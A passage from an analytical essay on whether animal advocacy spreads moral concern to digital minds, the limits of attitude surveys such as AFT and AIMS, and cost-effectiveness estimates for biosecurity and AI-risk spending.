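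The 95% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real share. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a Rethink Priorities report, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Shiller counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and an ability to learn, and leaves open whether they feel anything. More than 100 billion animals live on factory farms, far more than even a few billion digital minds, so the claim that most future minds will be digital depends on growth after 2050.

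### How concern might spread

Animal advocates might persuade people that every sentient being matters, and those people would then include an AI in their moral circle as soon as they believed it was sentient. But people can also object to cages because they feel sorry for hens, without adopting any principle that would extend to AI. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, adds that people might believe AI systems are sentient and still give them few rights, much as many people now do with animals.

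Advocacy might instead strengthen a general trait that psychologists call "moral expansiveness", the breadth of a person's moral concern. *Moral expansiveness short form* explains that this idea allows for degrees of concern, whereas the original image of a circle only separates beings inside it from beings outside. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) adapted the standard questionnaire to cover AI. People place beings such as robots and charity workers in an inner circle (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes of concern (1) or outside the boundary (0), and the researchers add up the points. If caring about hens makes someone more expansive in general, their concern for AI should rise too.

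People may have a limited amount of concern to give, though. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, older children gave at least basic consideration to more kinds of beings than younger ones did, but no more concern in total. That would fit a "quota" of compassion, in which including a new group leaves less concern for the others.

Becoming less prejudiced against one group might also make people less prejudiced against another. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) reviews research on this and other kinds of "moral spillover", the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviour from one setting to another. Much of the evidence concerns robots. Friendly contact with one robot has improved people's attitudes to robots in general, although in one study people who already disliked robots became more negative. Research on environmental habits suggests that spillover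 is more likely between similar actions, such as switching off a light and switching off a computer. It also suggests that adopting one green habit increases people's intentions to adopt others more reliably than it changes their behaviour. Hens and AI systems look and behave differently, which makes spillover between them less likely.

Lawyers could use a ruling about one kind of nonhuman as a precedent for another. In one prominent case, a New York court refused to recognise an elephant called Happy as a legal person. According to the animal advocate Tobias Leenaert, some of the judges were sympathetic, but an important argument against Happy was that society couldn't cope with the consequences of ruling in her favour. A court could make the same argument about AI systems, and it would be stronger if the economy depended on them.

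Activists can also move between causes without the public changing its mind, as some abolitionists did when they took up animal protection. More recently, the Sentience Institute, which started with farmed animals, has produced much of the research on attitudes to AI. Such moves are easy to see and could matter a good deal in a field as small as digital minds. But these activists, like the abolitionists, might have cared about both causes anyway.

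### People who care about both

People who care more about animals also tend to care more about humans. Faunalytics' *Devaluation Of Animals Is Linked To Devaluation Of Humans* summarises a study of more than 56,000 people in 46 European countries that found this pattern. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* found that two unusually altruistic groups were more morally expansive than a comparison group, and that more expansive people were more supportive of effective altruism.

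The evidence that concern for animals goes with concern for AI is thinner. Pauketat and Anthis surveyed 300 Americans and analysed 283 responses. The people who gave AI the most moral consideration tended to be science fiction fans, to feel positive emotions towards AI and to see no sharp boundary between humanity, nature and technology. They also scored low on "substratism", which is prejudice against minds that aren't biological. None of these is an attitude to animals, and the substratism result is partly circular, since agreeing that artificial beings always count for less than humans raises a person's score. Demographic traits explained 10% of the variation in how much mind people expected future AI to have, and science fiction fandom and views on social hierarchy together explained another 8%.

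Their expansiveness questionnaire gives a rough idea of how strong a general trait might be. It covers 12 beings, and its internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.80) implies an average correlation of about 0.25 between the ratings of any two. So people who show more concern for one being tend to show more for others, but the tendency is weak, and the average includes pairs of humans. The correlation can be much higher within a category. In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023) found a correlation of 0.91 between concern for farmed pigs and concern for farmed animals in general.

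Even a strong correlation between concern for animals and concern for AI wouldn't show that one causes the other. Age might affect both, for instance. *Becoming speciesist* (2025) cites evidence that children place greater moral value on animals than adults do. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, by Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, points to emerging evidence that children may give robots moral standing too. A survey of children and adults could therefore find that people who care about animals also care about robots, even if persuading an adult to care about hens wouldn't make that adult care more about robots.

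The same problem affects a 2016 study that researchers often cite as a sign of transfer. Children aged five and seven who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. But the study didn't assign dogs at random, and families that keep dogs may differ in other ways. A robot dog also looks like a dog, and Manoli and Pauketat doubt that concern for a real dog would extend to a language model with no body.

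### Experiments on transfer

Experiments could show whether concern for animals causes concern for digital minds, but few have tested this. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) noted that no studies had yet examined moral spillover in attitudes to AI. Its own two experiments tested spillover from one AI to others, and found that people judge AIs in general for one AI's immoral action. If that holds outside the laboratory, a scandal involving one AI could undo some of the sympathy advocates had won for digital minds.

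Ladak, Wilks and Anthis tried to increase concern for pigs in one experiment and for digital minds in another. In the first, 271 Americans read about a farmed pig's life in a crowded shed and its slaughter. In the second, 273 read about a brain emulation that works in a factory until it becomes obsolete and its owners shut it down. The researchers asked some readers to imagine how the pig or the emulation felt, asked others to stay objective, and gave the rest no instructions.

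Readers asked to imagine the pig's feelings averaged 5.12 out of 7 on concern for farmed pigs, compared with 4.72 for readers given no instructions. That difference could easily be due to chance. For emulations, the averages were 3.95 and 4.05. With about 90 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small benefit, but they show no sign of a large one.

These experiments also provide almost no evidence about whether concern carries over. The first included no questions about AI. The second included questions about farmed pigs, but the researchers combined the answers with ratings of dogs, trees, rocks and people. In any case, the instructions hadn't increased concern for emulations, so there was no increase to carry over to pigs.

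Carter Allen, who has worked with Caviola, came closer to testing this in an experiment posted in July 2024. About 400 Americans rated how bad it would be to harm a chimpanzee and a "digital human", an exact computer simulation of a person, on a scale where 100 means as bad as harming an ordinary human. The AI model GPT-4o then tried, over four rounds of conversation, to persuade each participant that harming one of these beings was as bad as harming a human. Participants could then revise all their ratings.

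The average rating for chimpanzees rose from 83.9 to 87.6 among people who had discussed chimpanzees (an effect of 0.36 standard deviations), and the average for digital humans rose from 44.4 to 56.9 among those who had discussed digital humans (0.59 standard deviations). Some of the change may have come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Everyone rated both beings twice, so the data include how ratings of digital humans changed after a conversation about chimpanzees. But Allen used those ratings as the control, to remove changes not caused by the arguments, and this would also have removed any concern that carried over from chimpanzees to digital humans. To measure that effect, the experiment would have needed a third group that talked about something unrelated.

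Allen's results still suggest that transfer is a slow way to help digital minds. Discussing digital humans directly raised their rating by 12.5 points. The conversation about chimpanzees raised the chimpanzees' rating by 3.7 points, so to match the direct discussion, it would have to raise digital humans' rating by more than three times as much as it raised the chimpanzees'. Hens might be a fairer test, because the chimpanzees' rating started so high that it had little room to rise.

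### What makes people care about an AI

People may respond to features of AI systems that are unrelated to animals. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, showed 1,163 Americans descriptions of pairs of artificial beings and asked which it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied at random across 11 features, and each participant saw seven. All 11 increased moral concern. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from "prosocial" behaviour, which included expressing emotions, recognising them in others, cooperating and acting on moral judgments.

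Many digital minds may have few of those features. Shiller expects most to run on servers and only a small proportion to be robots. In the median forecast, the most numerous are sociable products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters, which could win sympathy by talking to people. But the expected number of digital minds depends heavily on less likely scenarios with enormous populations. In those scenarios, most are participants in simulations or replacements for office workers, and people might never talk to them.

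Sentience also affects how much moral consideration people give AI, which is encouraging for advocates who rely on a general principle. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants, in which describing an AI as sentient increased moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did. But *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) notes that in earlier research, subjective experience increased moral consideration for AI less than one might expect.

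A larger obstacle is that people don't believe machines can feel. Caviola describes a study in which participants imagined a video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague, Emma, who looks, talks and shows emotion exactly like a human. They then learned that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed Emma had real feelings. Even so, 70% of participants attributed more sentience to an ant. Imagining a year of regular contact made little difference. Describing Emma as a complete emulation of a human brain, or giving Emma a lifelike robot body, only raised Emma's average sentience rating to the ant's level.

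An AI's pleas also did little to convince people that it could suffer. In another experiment that Caviola describes, people could earn more money by "harming" an AI, which vividly described its pain and begged them to stop. Their average rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100.

In Allen's experiment, people who rated a being's capacity to suffer 10 points higher also tended to rate harming it about 6.5 points worse. Participants rated chimpanzees' capacity to suffer at 87 out of 100 but digital humans' at only 54, although the description said that digital humans could suffer exactly as much as ordinary people. Concern for hens may therefore not spread to digital minds through the shared principle that suffering matters, because convincing people of that principle will do little for a machine they think can't suffer. Advocacy for fish or insects might prepare people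 better, because it involves taking seriously minds that are hard to recognise, but this is a guess.

People's concern for a being also depends on how they use it. *Minding some animals but not others* found that vegetarians and pescatarians judged dairy cows differently from beef cows, and laying hens differently from broilers, in ways that suited their own diets. If even people who have given up meat can judge animals this way, people who depend on AI workers can probably do the same with AI. Caviola expects developers, consumers and politicians to have reasons not to acknowledge AI sentience if doing so would be expensive. An earlier study, cited by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, found that people attributed more emotional experience to robots with a social purpose than to robots with an economic one, so digital minds used for economic work could get less sympathy.

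Chatbots may not need help from animal advocates. Ladak, Harris and Anthis mention users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app. When Caviola and Saad asked experts what proportion of citizens would think digital minds should have basic protection from harm, the median answer was 50%, though the answers varied widely. Experts' reasons for expecting support included direct contact with digital minds and the persuasive power of human language. Fish can't use language to persuade people, and neither can a program that sorts invoices. If animal advocacy has something distinctive to offer digital minds, it is probably practice in caring about beings that can't speak for themselves. Researchers most need to test whether that practice carries over to machines that don't talk.

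### An experiment that would settle the matter

A good test would randomly assign people to see a film that arouses pity for hens, a film that uses hens to argue that every sentient being matters, a film about digital minds, or something unrelated. Some months later, in what looked like a separate survey, researchers would measure everyone's concern for hens, fish, a talkative AI companion and a silent AI worker. They would also give participants real money to keep or donate, and ask about an unrelated good cause to identify people who had simply become more generous with their ratings.

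The key figure would be the rise in concern for the silent worker divided by the rise in concern for hens. If a film about hens raised concern for the worker by 1 point and concern for hens by 4, a quarter of its effect would have carried over. Comparing the two hen films would show whether campaigners need to argue for a principle, and the film about digital minds would show how much a direct appeal could achieve for the same money. A charity could also test real campaigns by choosing at random which towns to campaign in first.

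The experiment would have to be large. Suppose a hen film had the same effect as Allen's conversation about chimpanzees, 0.36 standard deviations, and a quarter of that effect carried over to concern for digital minds. To have an 80% chance of detecting the transfer, researchers would need nearly 2,000 people in each group, about ten times as many as Allen had. They would need more if the effect faded before the second survey.

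The public's answers might not apply to the people who build AI systems, and there are far fewer of them to study. With 1,000 developers, 250 in each group, the experiment could reliably detect transfer only if at least about 70% of the effect carried over.

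## Whether attitude surveys can measure progress

Experiments can measure how a message affects the people who see it, but to judge whether concern is growing across a whole country, advocates need to survey the public with the same questions every year or two. Animal Charity Evaluators argued in 2018 that a regularly repeated survey could help show whether animal advocates are changing attitudes. In principle, a funder could then divide the change by the cost of the advocacy and compare the result with the number of hens affected per dollar.

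### Two surveys of Americans

The Sentience Institute runs two attitude surveys. Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) covers farming and meat substitutes, and Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) covers AI systems that might be sentient. For each wave, the institute recruits a new sample of American adults and weights their answers to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, income and, in AIMS, education.

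The AFT survey began in October 2017 with 1,094 people and 17 questions, with further waves in 2019, 2020 (1,113 people), 2021 (1,532), 2023 and 2025. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2021* (Anthis and Ladak, 2025) contains the responses of all 7,165 participants, but the newest written report, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022), covers 2021. In that report, 49% of those with an opinion supported banning slaughterhouses, compared with 47% in 2017. Support for banning factory farming was 53%, up from 49%, and support for banning all animal farming was 39%, up from 33%. The overall score for opposition to animal farming showed no significant trend. Discouragingly for advocates, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2021) found that fewer people called animal farming one of the most important social issues in 2019 than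 in 2017, and that the number had not recovered by 2020.

AIMS measures views on whether AI systems have minds, how people should treat sentient ones, and how threatening AI seems. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 3,500 people, surveyed in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI systems deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for them. The newest published results, from 1,099 people in late 2024, are in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). The institute ran another wave in 2025, according to its *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026).

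Two survey waves in 2023, a few weeks apart, found 62% and 69.5% support for a ban on developing sentient AI. That gap is nearly as large as the whole rise from 58% in 2021 to 66% in 2024, and the rise looks steady only if the higher 2023 result is left out. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap between samples of this size, so something else must have differed, perhaps the surrounding questions or the people who agreed to take part.

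How participants are recruited affects survey results. In 2024, Pauketat and colleagues also gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where many academics find participants. Of these, 57% supported the ban, nine percentage points fewer than in the main sample, and the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific users also showed less moral concern for AI. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of that gap in concern, so weighting could not have removed it. A charity that used one recruiter before a campaign and another afterwards could easily mistake the effect of switching recruiters for the effect of the campaign.

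### How many people want to ban slaughterhouses

*Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) found that 47% of Americans would ban slaughterhouses. The result surprised Anthis, who had predicted between 15% and 42%. In the same survey, 97% agreed that whether to eat animals is a personal choice, which is hard to reconcile with banning slaughterhouses.

Illinois Extension (2018) reported that researchers at Oklahoma State University thought the 47% figure "frankly seemed outrageous", so they repeated the question and got the same result. They then asked those who agreed whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, and that they could not eat meat without them. About 27% said they had not, and excluding them lowers support to 34%. Even that may be too high, because anyone embarrassed by the follow-up question could have falsely claimed to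 have known.

F. Bailey Norwood, one of those researchers, later tested other explanations. The original survey had first asked about eating less meat and about discomfort with farming, which might have put people in an idealistic mood. In *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, Britton and Norwood (2022) varied the order of the questions for 2,354 people. A typical change in the preceding questions moved answers by only about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale. They also gave about half the sample longer statements that spelled out the consequences, such as "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat," and agreement fell significantly.

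That comparison is unusually clean, because people from the same sample saw one of the two versions at random. But the longer statement asks for a personal promise as well as explaining the policy, and someone might sincerely want a law that binds everybody without being willing to give up meat alone.

In 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* described a proposed ban in Congress to respondents, defined a slaughterhouse, and gave an argument on each side. It also asked some respondents to explain their answers.

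| Version of the question | Support for a ban |
|---|---|
| AFT 2017, leaving out "no opinion" | 47% |
| AFT 2017, counting "no opinion" | 43% |
| Oklahoma State, without those who said they had misunderstood | 34% |
| Rethink Priorities, arguments on both sides | 20% |
| The same, with a request for reasons (first survey) | 8% |
| The same, with a request for reasons (second survey) | 16% |

Rethink Priorities' second survey is more reliable than its first because it had 2,698 respondents rather than 700. In the first, the 95% confidence interval was 11% to 35% when people weren't asked for reasons and 4% to 14% when they were, so the effect of asking is uncertain. Both surveys used Prolific, which may account for part of the drop from AFT. Support might also have been higher if the argument in favour had been about cruelty. Instead, it was that killing animals is wrong, which few meat-eaters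 accept, while the argument against was that existing practices are humane.

Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, is another possible explanation. Britton and Norwood looked for it in questions unrelated to food and found no significant effect. AFT allows a more direct test because its statements include "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses," according to Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026). If 47% of one sample agreed with supporting a ban and 65% of a matching sample agreed with opposing it, the total would be 112%, so at least 12% of people would agree with whichever statement they were shown.

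A biased survey question can still measure progress if the bias stays constant. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high still shows whether someone has lost weight. But the bias in the question about banning slaughterhouses probably depends on how much people have thought about a ban. If a serious campaign for one began, opponents would tell voters what they stood to lose, and recorded support might fall even as the cause gained committed followers.

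### Answers, votes and purchases

In surveys, Americans strongly disapprove of ordinary farming methods. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* found that 82–85% opposed confining animals in cages, crates and cramped barns and culling male chicks. Sentient Media's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices* cites a 2023 poll by the ASPCA, an animal welfare charity, in which 75% supported banning new factory farms. Yet 90% of the main AIMS sample in 2024 described themselves as meat-eaters, and most of the meat they buy comes from farms that use these methods.

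People can be sincere when they tell pollsters they support a ban on something they buy. Rethink Priorities cites research on a "vote-buy gap", in which many people vote to ban eggs that they buy themselves. One shopper who pays extra for cage-free eggs has almost no effect, while a law changes every farm and imposes the same cost on competitors. Purchases can therefore understate support for a law, though abstract survey questions can overstate it.

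Votes are a better check on polls about policy, though comparable ones are rare. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, backed a ban on new slaughterhouses inside the city. That share is very close to the AFT figure, but it is weak evidence of concern for animals, because the campaigners said they mainly didn't want a slaughterhouse nearby and had no objection to slaughterhouses elsewhere.

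AFT can also fail to detect changes in how companies treat animals. Campaigners won cage-free pledges while its overall score showed no clear trend, so the lack of a trend is not evidence that those campaigns failed.

### What new chatbots do to the answers

The first AIMS wave took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the next came months after the release. According to the Sentience Institute's summary, *Public opinion on AI safety*, moral concern for AI systems rose between the two waves, as did the tendency to see minds in them and the expectation that they would do harm.

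Advocates for digital minds probably caused little of the change in attitudes between the 2021 and 2023 survey waves. Noah Birnbaum estimated in 2026 that the field had fewer than 50 full-time workers, and it was presumably smaller in 2023. Millions of people, however, had started using ChatGPT between the two waves. Anyone who used those waves to evaluate an advocacy group would have credited the group with ChatGPT's effect. Surveys could also make advocacy look less effective than it is. If AI starts to take many people's jobs and sympathy for it falls, a good campaign could look useless because it only slowed the decline.

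Some AIMS questions are also ambiguous. A person might support a ban on sentient AI because the AI could suffer or because it could be dangerous. Moral concern and fear both rose after 2021, so growing support for the ban doesn't show which of them drove it. The question about legal rights measures moral concern better, and separate questions about treatment and threat distinguish concern from fear better than either ban question does.

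Other surveys suggest that belief in AI sentience is common but well short of a majority view. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a representative survey in which around 20% of American adults thought sentient AI already existed. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 17% thought so, 45% disagreed and 38% weren't sure. These figures don't clearly show that chatbots are persuading people that AI is already sentient.

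Experts are no more united than the public. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a survey in which both AI researchers and the public supported welfare protections for potentially sentient AI but disagreed widely about when it might arrive. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026). The survey covered AI consciousness among other subjects, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on every statement. For example, 74% of the public but 32% of the practitioners strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative. Most respondents were European, and the researchers recruited them through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for either group as a whole. They also aren't directly comparable with AIMS results,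 because AIMS surveys Americans and uses different questions.

### The smallest change a survey can detect

Even with perfect questions and no new chatbots, two waves of about 1,000 people can reveal only large changes. For a share near half, the uncertainty in the difference between two separate samples, known as its standard error, is:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points

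At the usual 95% confidence level, a difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.4 points, to count as statistically significant. A campaign that really moved opinion by 4.4 points would have only an even chance of passing that test, because sampling error would push the measured change below the threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the real change has to be about 6.3 points.

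Weighting widens the margin of error a little, because it gives some answers more influence than others. Sentience Institute gave the 2017 AFT survey a margin of error of 3.6 points, which implies that its 1,094 respondents gave the same precision as an unweighted sample of about 740. The 1,532 respondents in 2021 were equivalent to an unweighted sample of 1,152. A difference between those two waves has to be at least about 4.6 points to be statistically significant.

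The nearly six-point rise in support for banning all animal farming roughly meets that threshold. But across 17 questions, there would be a 58% chance of at least one "significant" change even if attitudes had not changed and the answers were independent of one another. The lack of a trend in Ladak and Anthis's overall score is therefore better evidence than any single rise.

The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so reaching the 4.4-point threshold would mean changing the minds of about 12 million people. A $1 million campaign would have to persuade them for less than 9 cents each. If persuading someone costs $10, which is an optimistic guess, the campaign would persuade 100,000 people and move national opinion by 0.04 points. Detecting that shift would take around 13 million respondents in each survey wave.

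Surveys of this size therefore can't show that such a campaign failed, either. In the earlier example, $1 million of moral circle work had to raise the chance of a good future by only 0.00059 percentage points to match extinction risk work. A campaign could conceivably do that, or fall far short, without any detectable change in AIMS or AFT results.

Surveys may be better able to measure progress in small groups. Loakman and Lin had 76 AI practitioners, and comparing two samples of that size could detect only a change of at least about 16 points. But $1 million spread over 1,000 developers is $1,000 each, enough for long conversations, seminars or fellowships, and a 16-point change among them would mean persuading only 160 people.

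### Designs that would tell a funder more

Surveying the same people repeatedly would make it easier to detect changes in attitudes. Someone who cared about animals last year will probably care this year, so much of the variation between two separate samples disappears when the same people answer twice. If the correlation between their two answers is 0.7, a panel of 1,000 can detect a change of 2.4 points, compared with 4.4 points for two separate samples of that size. AIMS can't do this because it excludes past respondents. But people who know they will face the same questions again may think about the subject more, and excluding past respondents avoids this. Panels also lose members over time, and those who stay may be unusually interested in the subject.

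Even with a panel, researchers could not separate the effect of a campaign from that of a new chatbot. They would also need a comparison group that gets the chatbot but not the campaign. A charity could choose 40 similar towns, campaign in a random 20, and survey 100 people in each town afterwards. People in the same town tend to resemble one another, so surveying 2,000 people in 20 towns gives less information than surveying 2,000 people from all over the country. If 1% of the variation in answers lies between towns, each group of 2,000 gives about as much information as 1,000 independent respondents. The trial can then detect a difference of 4.4 points, the same as two national waves.

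This design allows more spending per person. If the 20 campaign towns have a million adults between them, a difference of 4.4 points is 44,000 people, and a $1 million budget allows about $23 for each of them instead of 9 cents. News about AI would reach both sets of towns, so its effects would largely cancel out. The design suits advertising, school programmes and local ballot campaigns. It can't test lobbying at an AI company, whose products reach every town, and it will understate the effect of a campaign that spreads online to the comparison towns.

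Researchers running a regional trial could reuse five AFT questions from a Sentience Institute experiment on whether learning about animal-free food technology affects opposition to animal farming. Funders could then compare different approaches on one scale.

Suppose such a trial costs $1 million and raises support for a farm-animal law by 5 points, or 50,000 people, at $20 each. If only 2 points remain a year later, the cost rises to $50 per lasting supporter. The charity could then run the trial where a relevant measure was about to go to a vote. If a 2-point gain in the survey produced a 1-point gain at the ballot box, a funder would count each extra supporter as half a vote, at $100 per vote.

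## What a dollar buys in AI safety and biosecurity

Nobody can count the extinctions a grant prevents the way campaigners count the hens that leave cages. If humanity survives to 2100, that won't show that any project helped, because it might well have survived anyway. As Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley point out in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, no event has ever killed 5 billion people, so nobody can estimate the risk of one from how often it has happened.

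Estimates of what extinction risk work achieves therefore combine two guesses with a budget:

fall in extinction probability per dollar = total risk × share of that risk removed ÷ dollars spent

If the risk is 1% and $1 billion removes a tenth of it, the money lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

### The price of pandemic protection in 2017

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity using three models of extinction risk. One model used an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one.

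Another model covered laboratory research on dangerous pathogens. An earlier risk assessment had put the annual chance of an American laboratory accident starting a global pandemic at 0.002–0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then quadrupled it because they assumed that three-quarters of the research happens outside the United States. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

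For their remaining model, Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Attacks with chemical or biological weapons become about a third as likely each time the death toll rises tenfold. They extended that pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people and assumed that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. They treated wars similarly.

For the cost, they started from a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They put a century of this protection at $250 billion. They assumed that it would cut extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone who built a pathogen that dangerous would probably design it to defeat medicine. Extinction would cost about 10^16 years of life, roughly what 10 billion people would live through in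 1.6 million years. With the survey's 2% risk, the cost per year of life saved is:

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $0.125

| Risk model | Extinctions expected per century | Cost per life-year | Cost with a 5% annual discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005–0.02 | $0.125–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

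The low prices come from counting the many people who could live in the future, not from evidence that health systems prevent extinction cheaply. In the last column, which gives distant generations almost no weight, only the survey model stays within the $100,000 that rich countries usually consider reasonable for a year of healthy life. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought the survey's answers were probably unreliable, but warned that their other models left out future advances in biotechnology, which they saw as the main source of danger.

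The philosopher David Thorstad argues in a series of posts that estimates of this kind are inflated, partly because a high risk shortens the future that a project saves. Hayley Clatterbuck (2024) explains this point in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on work at Rethink Priorities. If a 2% risk recurs every century, humanity can expect to last about 50 more centuries rather than 16,000, and the cost per life-year rises from 12.5 cents to $25. A risk of 0.2% per century also gives $25, because there is a tenth as much risk to remove but ten times as much future to save. So a larger total risk makes the work look better only if the danger is temporary.

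### A billion dollars against AI risk

For AI, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill acknowledged in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that "there is no hard quantitative evidence". Expert estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI tended to fall between 1% and 10%, but Greaves and MacAskill conservatively used 0.1% for the coming century. They estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce this probability by at least 1%, or 0.001 percentage points.

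Each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives on their smallest estimate of the future, 10^14 lives, and as much as saving a trillion on their main estimate, 10^24. The catastrophes they consider include AI takeovers that leave a populous civilisation, so not all of this benefit comes from preventing extinction.

These figures also date from a time when the only major foundation focused on these issues spent under $30 million a year on them, so $1 billion would have covered more than 30 years of its grants. Budgets have grown a good deal since then, which may have changed what an additional dollar achieves.

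The result is proportional to each guess. If the total risk is ten times higher, at 1%, the same $1 billion removes 0.01 percentage points. If the share of the risk it prevents is also ten times higher, it removes 0.1 points. If both original guesses are instead ten times too high, it removes 0.00001 points. A reasonable person might choose any of these inputs.

According to Clatterbuck, people who study existential risk typically estimate in surveys that an effective project removes 0.001 to 0.1 points of risk per $1 billion, a hundredfold range. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is at the bottom of that range. The difference matters even to someone who ignores future generations. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the EA Forum, includes a calculation that cutting the risk by one point for less than $234 billion would save present lives more cheaply than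 the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. One point costs $1 trillion at the low end of the surveyed range, which is above that threshold, and $10 billion at the high end, which is well below it.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what people should pay if they cared only about their own survival. Jones assumed that the risk over ten years is 1%, that spending could lower it to 0.5% at best, and that spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. In this model, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The best amount is zero if the total risk is 0.1% instead, and also in a third of the simulations in which Jones varied the inputs at random.

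Even the baseline recommendation looks too high. Jones puts GDP at about $85,000 per person, so ten years of this spending would cost each American about $134,000. In return, the risk of death would fall by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at Jones's value of $10 million per life. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with the loss of one year's consumption. It is still informative about how sensitive the recommendation is to total risk, since a tenfold change in that risk can reduce the recommended spending from a huge amount to nothing.

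### A much cheaper plan

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1–3%. His plan combines protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and medical countermeasures, and his team thinks it could at least halve the danger. His post *The Four Pillars* suggests that the first three might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

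Putting those numbers into the formula gives a far better return than any of the earlier estimates:

| Estimate | Total risk | Share removed | Cost | Points removed per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, average of the two lower-risk models from 2017 | 0.0045% | 1% | $250 billion | 0.00000018 |
| Pandemics, highest survey figure from 2017 | 2% | 1% | $250 billion | 0.00008 |
| AI, Greaves and MacAskill | 0.1% | 1% | $1 billion | 0.001 |
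| Pandemics, Snyder-Beattie's plan | 1–3% | 50% | $1 billion | 0.5–1.5 |

The first row uses an average that Greaves and MacAskill calculated. The last row probably makes the plan look better than it is, because a catastrophe that threatens survival might still leave survivors, and because the halving may depend on medical countermeasures that the $1 billion doesn't cover. Snyder-Beattie was also using the interview to recruit people to carry out the plan.

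Still, Snyder-Beattie helped to produce both the lowest and the highest figures, which differ by a factor of between 3 million and 8 million. The guesses about total risk differ by a factor of 220 to 660, and the estimates of the share removed per dollar differ by a factor of 12,500. Some of the gap reflects a real difference between the projects, but none of it comes from an observed fall in extinction risk. The 2017 estimate was for spending on health systems in general, while the new plan is specifically for the worst pandemics. Snyder-Beattie also now worries about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them.

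### What funders can check

Biosecurity has some unusually concrete goals. *The Four Pillars* proposes that most of the world's critical workers should be able to get an elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber mask, within 24 hours. Such a mask typically filters out at least 99% of particles. If the masks also filter exhaled air, two wearers cut the particles passing between them by a factor of 10,000. The plan budgets less than $500 million for 30 million American workers, or under $17 each. Good masks now cost up to $50, although some manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5.

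The goal for detection is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it. If infections double every three days, a month allows ten doublings, so the system has to raise the alarm by the time about one person in 1,000 has been infected. For buildings, randomly chosen people should be able to use a guidebook and available materials to cut a building's airborne pathogens at least a thousandfold within two weeks.

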